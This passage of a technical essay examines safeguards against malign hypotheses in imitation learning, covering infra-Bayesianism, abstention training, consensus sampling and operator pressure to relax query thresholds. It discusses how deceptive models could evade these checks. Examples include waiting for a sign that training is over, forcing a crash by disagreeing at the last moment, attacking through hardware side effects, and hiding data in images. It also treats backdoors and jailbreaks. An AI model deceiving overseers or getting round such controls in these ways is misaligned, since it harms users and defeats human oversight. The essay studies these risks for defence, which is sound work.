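Suppose the best honest hypothesis about a sales representative is a close approximation, while a malign hypothesis models her exactly until it errs. Each time she acts, the honest hypothesis gives her action a probability 1 per cent lower than the malign one does. The honest hypothesis's weight relative to the malign one's falls by a factor of about 23,000 after 1,000 actions, and by more than 10⁴³ after 10,000. The honest hypothesis eventually drops out of the top set, whatever α the designer chose for the conservative imitator.

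This can't be expected to happen to the true hypothesis, because the inverse of its weight never rises on average. An approximation lacks this protection, and an unlucky order of events can also hurt it. For example, one honest hypothesis may predict well how the representative handles complaints, and another how she handles prices. A month of complaints could push the second out of the top set just before a question about prices on which only it would have disagreed with the rest.

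A designer can tolerate small errors, as Szita and Szepesvári did for KWIK learning. A learner that makes such errors can still be the basis of an efficient reinforcement learning agent. But a malign hypothesis can also make errors within the tolerance.

Cohen points out in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that an imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator it models, but this does not avoid the problem if the two try to predict each other. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some set H. The strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H, and if Bob uses it, Alice's assumption about him is false. A learner's assumption about its demonstrator could be false for the same reason if the demonstrator adapts to the learner.

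### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesianism, a theory she developed with Alex Appel. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, she explains that an ordinary Bayesian learner is certain that the world is computationally simple, because it can only work with computationally simple hypotheses. If the world is not that simple, the usual theorems about the learner's predictions no longer apply.

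An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In Kosoy's example of an endless sequence of bits, the hypothesis "every even bit is zero" corresponds to the set of all distributions under which the even bits are certain to be zero. The odd bits can follow any pattern, even one no computer could produce, and the hypothesis is still exactly true. Similarly, "the representative never offers more than 20 per cent off" can be true even if no hypothesis predicts the wording of her emails.

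The agent gives each of these sets a prior weight and judges a plan by

sum over hypotheses of (weight × lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set).

Suppose that under the only hypothesis, a call leads to a sale with a probability between 30 and 45 per cent, and a brochure does so with a probability of exactly 35 per cent. The agent sends the brochure, because 35 is more than 30, the lowest probability for a call. An ordinary Bayesian who considered every figure in the range equally likely would call.

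Such an agent can't simply update each distribution by Bayes' rule, because it may then abandon a plan it was right to make. The plan may have accepted a poor result in one situation to avoid a disaster in another. Once the first situation arises, the updated distributions no longer include the second, which was the reason for the compromise. The infra-Bayesian update therefore also records the reward the plan would have earned in the situations that did not arise.

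Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working prototype in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In a test where part of the environment's behaviour had no known probabilities, the prototype had lower worst-case regret than standard agents. But it handles only problems in which actions do not change later situations, so the test could not include traps.

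Kosoy and Pathak study how much computation this kind of learning needs. In their game, the learner chooses an option, and an adversary then picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows. They measure the learner's regret against the best reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. In one case, where each hypothesis consists of linear equations that link options to average outcomes, they found an efficient learner whose regret grows roughly as √T over T rounds, and no learner can do much better. Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient method.

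The true hypothesis must still be in the learner's set, although it may now describe only part of the world, and the learner cannot defer. In the simplest version of the algorithm, if the learner's current estimate leaves no possible outcome for some option, the learner tries that option to see what happens. This is a sensible way to learn when mistakes are recoverable, but where there are traps, the learner should ask a mentor instead.

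Using sets of distributions doesn't remove the malign-to-true ratio either. Malign hypotheses with 99.9 per cent of the weight still supply 99.9 per cent of the sum above. A partial description of a person could be far shorter than a complete one, which would raise w, but malign hypotheses can be partial too. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy expected infra-Bayesianism to deal with missing hypotheses, while Christiano was fairly uncertain that it would work.

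### One network instead of many hypotheses

In the same discussion, Hubinger objected that developers will not compare large numbers of hypotheses. They train a neural network by gradient descent, which starts from one network and improves it in small steps. Hubinger expects such local search to remain more efficient than global search for any amount of computing power. Local search finds whichever accurate network is easiest to reach. If that network is malign, it doesn't help that a true hypothesis exists elsewhere.

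Cohen replied that a system can't be very intelligent without considering diverse hypotheses. For example, someone who hears an ambiguous remark has to think of several meanings before asking which one the speaker intended. Hubinger answered that the search itself does not need this ability, since evolution produced intelligent predictors without being one. A trained network might then weigh many possibilities internally, but a deferral rule could use them only if the designer knew how to extract them.

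The designer could train several networks and defer when they disagree. The runners-up from a single training run are mostly earlier versions of the same network and are likely to share its faults, although keeping them might take little extra computation because most of the computation in learning goes into the search. Separate training runs multiply the training computation by the number of networks, and every answer then requires running them all. Christiano estimates that the margin rule would multiply the computation for each answer by ε/δ, and this increase is in addition to the others if the designer also has to find that many distinct hypotheses.

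Kosoy argued that any effective learning method must approximate Bayesian learning for some rich prior, so a deferral rule should have some counterpart for neural networks. She suggested training networks from different random starting points, or evolving a population of them, and checking how well they agree. Hubinger doubted that this would produce enough variety, because networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. He cited evidence that the differences shrink as networks get larger.

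Shared errors limit how much adding networks can help. If ten networks each miss 1 per cent of dangerous cases independently, the chance that all ten miss a given case is 10⁻²⁰. But if half of each network's misses come from a weakness they all share, all ten miss at least 0.5 per cent of dangerous cases, and a thousand networks would too. Another commenter raised this worry about ensembles, and Cohen agreed, saying he claimed to have solved the problem only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

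### Training a learner to abstain

Kosoy also proposed training a network to know when to ask. The designer generates a great many artificial environments from a prior that favours simple programs and limits their computing time. The network learns to predict in all of them, and it earns nothing when it queries. When it predicts, it earns

1 − (1 − b) × the largest value of (predicted probability + s) ÷ (true probability + s),

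where the largest value is taken over all possible outcomes, and b and s are small numbers that the designer sets. The designer can calculate this because the true probabilities are known in an artificial environment.

With b = 0.1 and s = 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. If the network gives a 10 per cent chance to an outcome whose true chance is 1 per cent, the ratio is 5.5 and the network loses 3.95. Predicting is better than querying only while the ratio stays below about 1.11 for every outcome. The formula therefore penalizes giving a harmful action too much probability, which is the error a malign hypothesis would need to make. Kosoy thought the exact formula was probably not quite right.

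Kosoy supported the idea by arguing that a malign predictor, one that deliberately makes a false prediction, must contain the information that the prediction is false. Another predictor could use the same information to abstain. In her view, a learning method powerful enough to find the malign predictor should therefore be powerful enough to find the cautious one.

Hubinger disagreed, because a search finds what is easy to reach. A simple goal combined with good planning can lead to deception without any explicit code for it, while the goal of abstaining whenever a prediction might be wrong may take much longer to specify. A deceptive network would also earn high rewards during training. It could wait for a sign that training was over, such as the published factors of a number that nobody could factor during training.

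Kosoy answered that the artificial environments would contain no such sign. If the real world is effectively another draw from the same prior, the network can't distinguish it from the training environments. Running the network in n of them, each for as long as the planned deployment, would reduce the chance of failure to the order of 1/n. Reducing it to one in a million would take about a million simulated deployments, which Kosoy said would require a prohibitive, though not exponential, amount of computation.

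Hubinger did not believe that a network trained only on artificial data could be competitive, because successful designs exploit regularities in real data. Later training on real data would probably overwhelm whatever caution the network had learned. Kosoy replied that Hubinger was then really objecting to realizability, not neural networks. Hubinger agreed that this was the difficulty under Kosoy's definition, but seriously questioned whether realizability would hold in practice.

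### A test of consensus among models

Consensus sampling starts with k existing models, so the designer doesn't have to search for a prior. The designer sets s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the number of attempts before the system abstains. Kalai and colleagues' safety guarantee doesn't require the designer to know which models are safe or to define what counts as unsafe.

They tested the method on images with hidden messages. Three sources generated pictures for 30 prompts, such as a horse running through a meadow. Two used the open model Janus-Pro-7B normally. The third used it to hide a fictitious credit card number in the picture, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of its images, although they looked ordinary. Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never did in 30 trials per setting:

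| Attempts allowed (R) | Abstentions expected from the theory | Abstentions observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 25% | 23% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 6% | 0% |

With so few trials, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12 per cent. The test was also favourable because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely, which separately trained models would not. Kalai and colleagues call the test a sanity check. They note that overlap is easier to achieve for short, constrained answers, and that for a yes-or-no decision it is the same as agreement.

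They expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and some of them work on many models at once. Malign behaviour that arises from a shared training method would also affect many models at once. If all the models behave well until the same moment and then agree on a harmful answer, the system accepts it.

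### When asking is dangerous

Kosoy's margin rule assumes that a query never makes safe behaviour unsafe. Suppose a self-driving car asks its owner to take over one second before a crash. If the car accurately imitates what its owner does when asked to take over, the query seems to make no difference, because if the owner would crash in that second, the car would crash too.

But the designer wanted a car that drives like an attentive owner, not a startled one. If an attentive driver would crash in 1 of 1,000 such emergencies and a startled driver in 1 of 10, a malign hypothesis can make a crash 100 times as likely without ever controlling the car, just by disagreeing at the right moment. The owner's reply then eliminates the hypothesis, but too late to prevent the crash. The theorem on unlikely events doesn't cover this, because it compares the imitator with a demonstrator who acts throughout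 and whose behavior doesn't change after the imitator has been acting.

Having the owner watch the road constantly would solve the problem but save the owner little work. The car could instead warn the owner whenever it predicts that its hypotheses might soon disagree. This requires extra queries, since many of the predicted disagreements will never happen, and it fails if the malign hypothesis shows no sign of disagreement until the last second.

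Queries can also come all at once. Consider a company that runs a million copies of an email assistant, each of which handles one message a minute and queries once in 10,000 messages. The company needs staff who can answer 100 queries a minute. If a news story then prompts every client to send a message on which the hypotheses disagree, a million queries arrive in the same minute, and the staff need about a week to answer them. Copies of one learner are especially prone to this because they have the same hypotheses. Having the same hypotheses also makes the problem easier to fix when the messages are alike, since one answer can settle the matter for every copy. Christiano's worry about a simultaneous halt still applies when the million messages are different, or when people rely on the machines every minute.

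A query is useless if the person can no longer answer. In Holtman's example, the imitator kills the demonstrator because α is too high, and its later queries return "no action". The theory treats the demonstrator's policy as fixed from the start, and the imitator comes to match it. Holtman concluded that the policy that fits the whole record is then that of a demonstrator who always intended to be killed. A fixed policy can still lead to very different behaviour depending on how the learner is built, and Holtman recommended causal models for studying how the learner and the demonstrator affect each other. Treating the policy as fixed would also be a problem if the learner only tired, misled or frightened the person, because the learner would count the resulting answers as correct.

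### Attacks that bypass the output

A deferral rule examines predictions, but running a program also has physical effects, such as using power, producing heat and taking time. Kosoy pointed out that a malign hypothesis might attack through these side effects instead of its output. It could then predict correctly in every round, and no rule described so far would query because of it. A cautious threshold could increase this risk, since enumeration and the margin rule have to run every surviving hypothesis, including those with very little weight.

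The best defence Kosoy knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Cohen agreed that his method does not cover these attacks.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a subroutine inside an imitator is unlikely to try to influence the world outside its computation. They consider a subroutine that directs the imitator's attention and whose goal is accurate prediction. Engineers build computers so that the hardware follows the program reliably, so the subroutine's choices will never have visibly affected the outside world before the computation ended. A model of its surroundings that includes only the computation explains everything it has experienced, while a model in which its choices also affect the Earth needs an extra component that no observation supports. By Occam's razor, the subroutine should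 prefer the simpler model, which gives it no reason to look for a way out of the computation.

This is persuasive for a subroutine that learns only from experience. It is less persuasive for the agents in Christiano's argument, who are supposed to work out by reasoning alone that someone is running their universe to make predictions. Such agents might also reason about the hardware, although they would have to guess its details without feedback.

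### Pressure to relax the threshold

A learner that asks too often gives its operators a reason to raise α, and Cohen thought malign hypotheses might wait patiently for that. In the earlier example with odds of 1,024 to 1, raising α from 0.0009 to 0.002 removes the true hypothesis from the top set. Fewer hypotheses can then cause a query, so the learner asks less often. The operators would see the same drop in queries if the learner had finished learning.

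Designers of real systems feel a similar pressure. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* objects that consensus sampling abstains so often that it becomes less useful, and proposes a version that never abstains. After R failed attempts, it returns one of the answers it has already rejected. This adds a term to the limit on risk:

(chance that all R attempts fail) × (chance that the answer returned is then unsafe).

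The paper treats this term as negligible when R is large, but whether it is negligible depends on how much the models overlap. If each attempt succeeds only 0.1 per cent of the time, ten attempts all fail in 99 per cent of cases, and nearly every answer is one the original method would have withheld.

Rejected answers are also more likely to be harmful than others. In the image test, the steganographic source supplies a third of all candidates but about two-thirds of the rejected ones. The new version bases its final choice on the highest probabilities that the models assign, and this source assigns its own image a probability of 1. With s = 2 and R = 4, all attempts would fail about 6 per cent of the time, and the system would release the hidden number in about 59 per cent of those cases. The paper nevertheless reports that its method was safer than consensus sampling in its own experiments,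 which used other models and attacks.

Before raising the threshold, an operator could check how much of the hypotheses' weight past replies eliminated. Early replies should eliminate a large share of the remaining weight. If each new reply removes only one low-weight hypothesis, the remaining hypotheses are mostly ones that rarely err, and raising the threshold is especially risky. Kosoy's margin rule becomes stricter at this stage, when the person answering is most likely to have lost patience.
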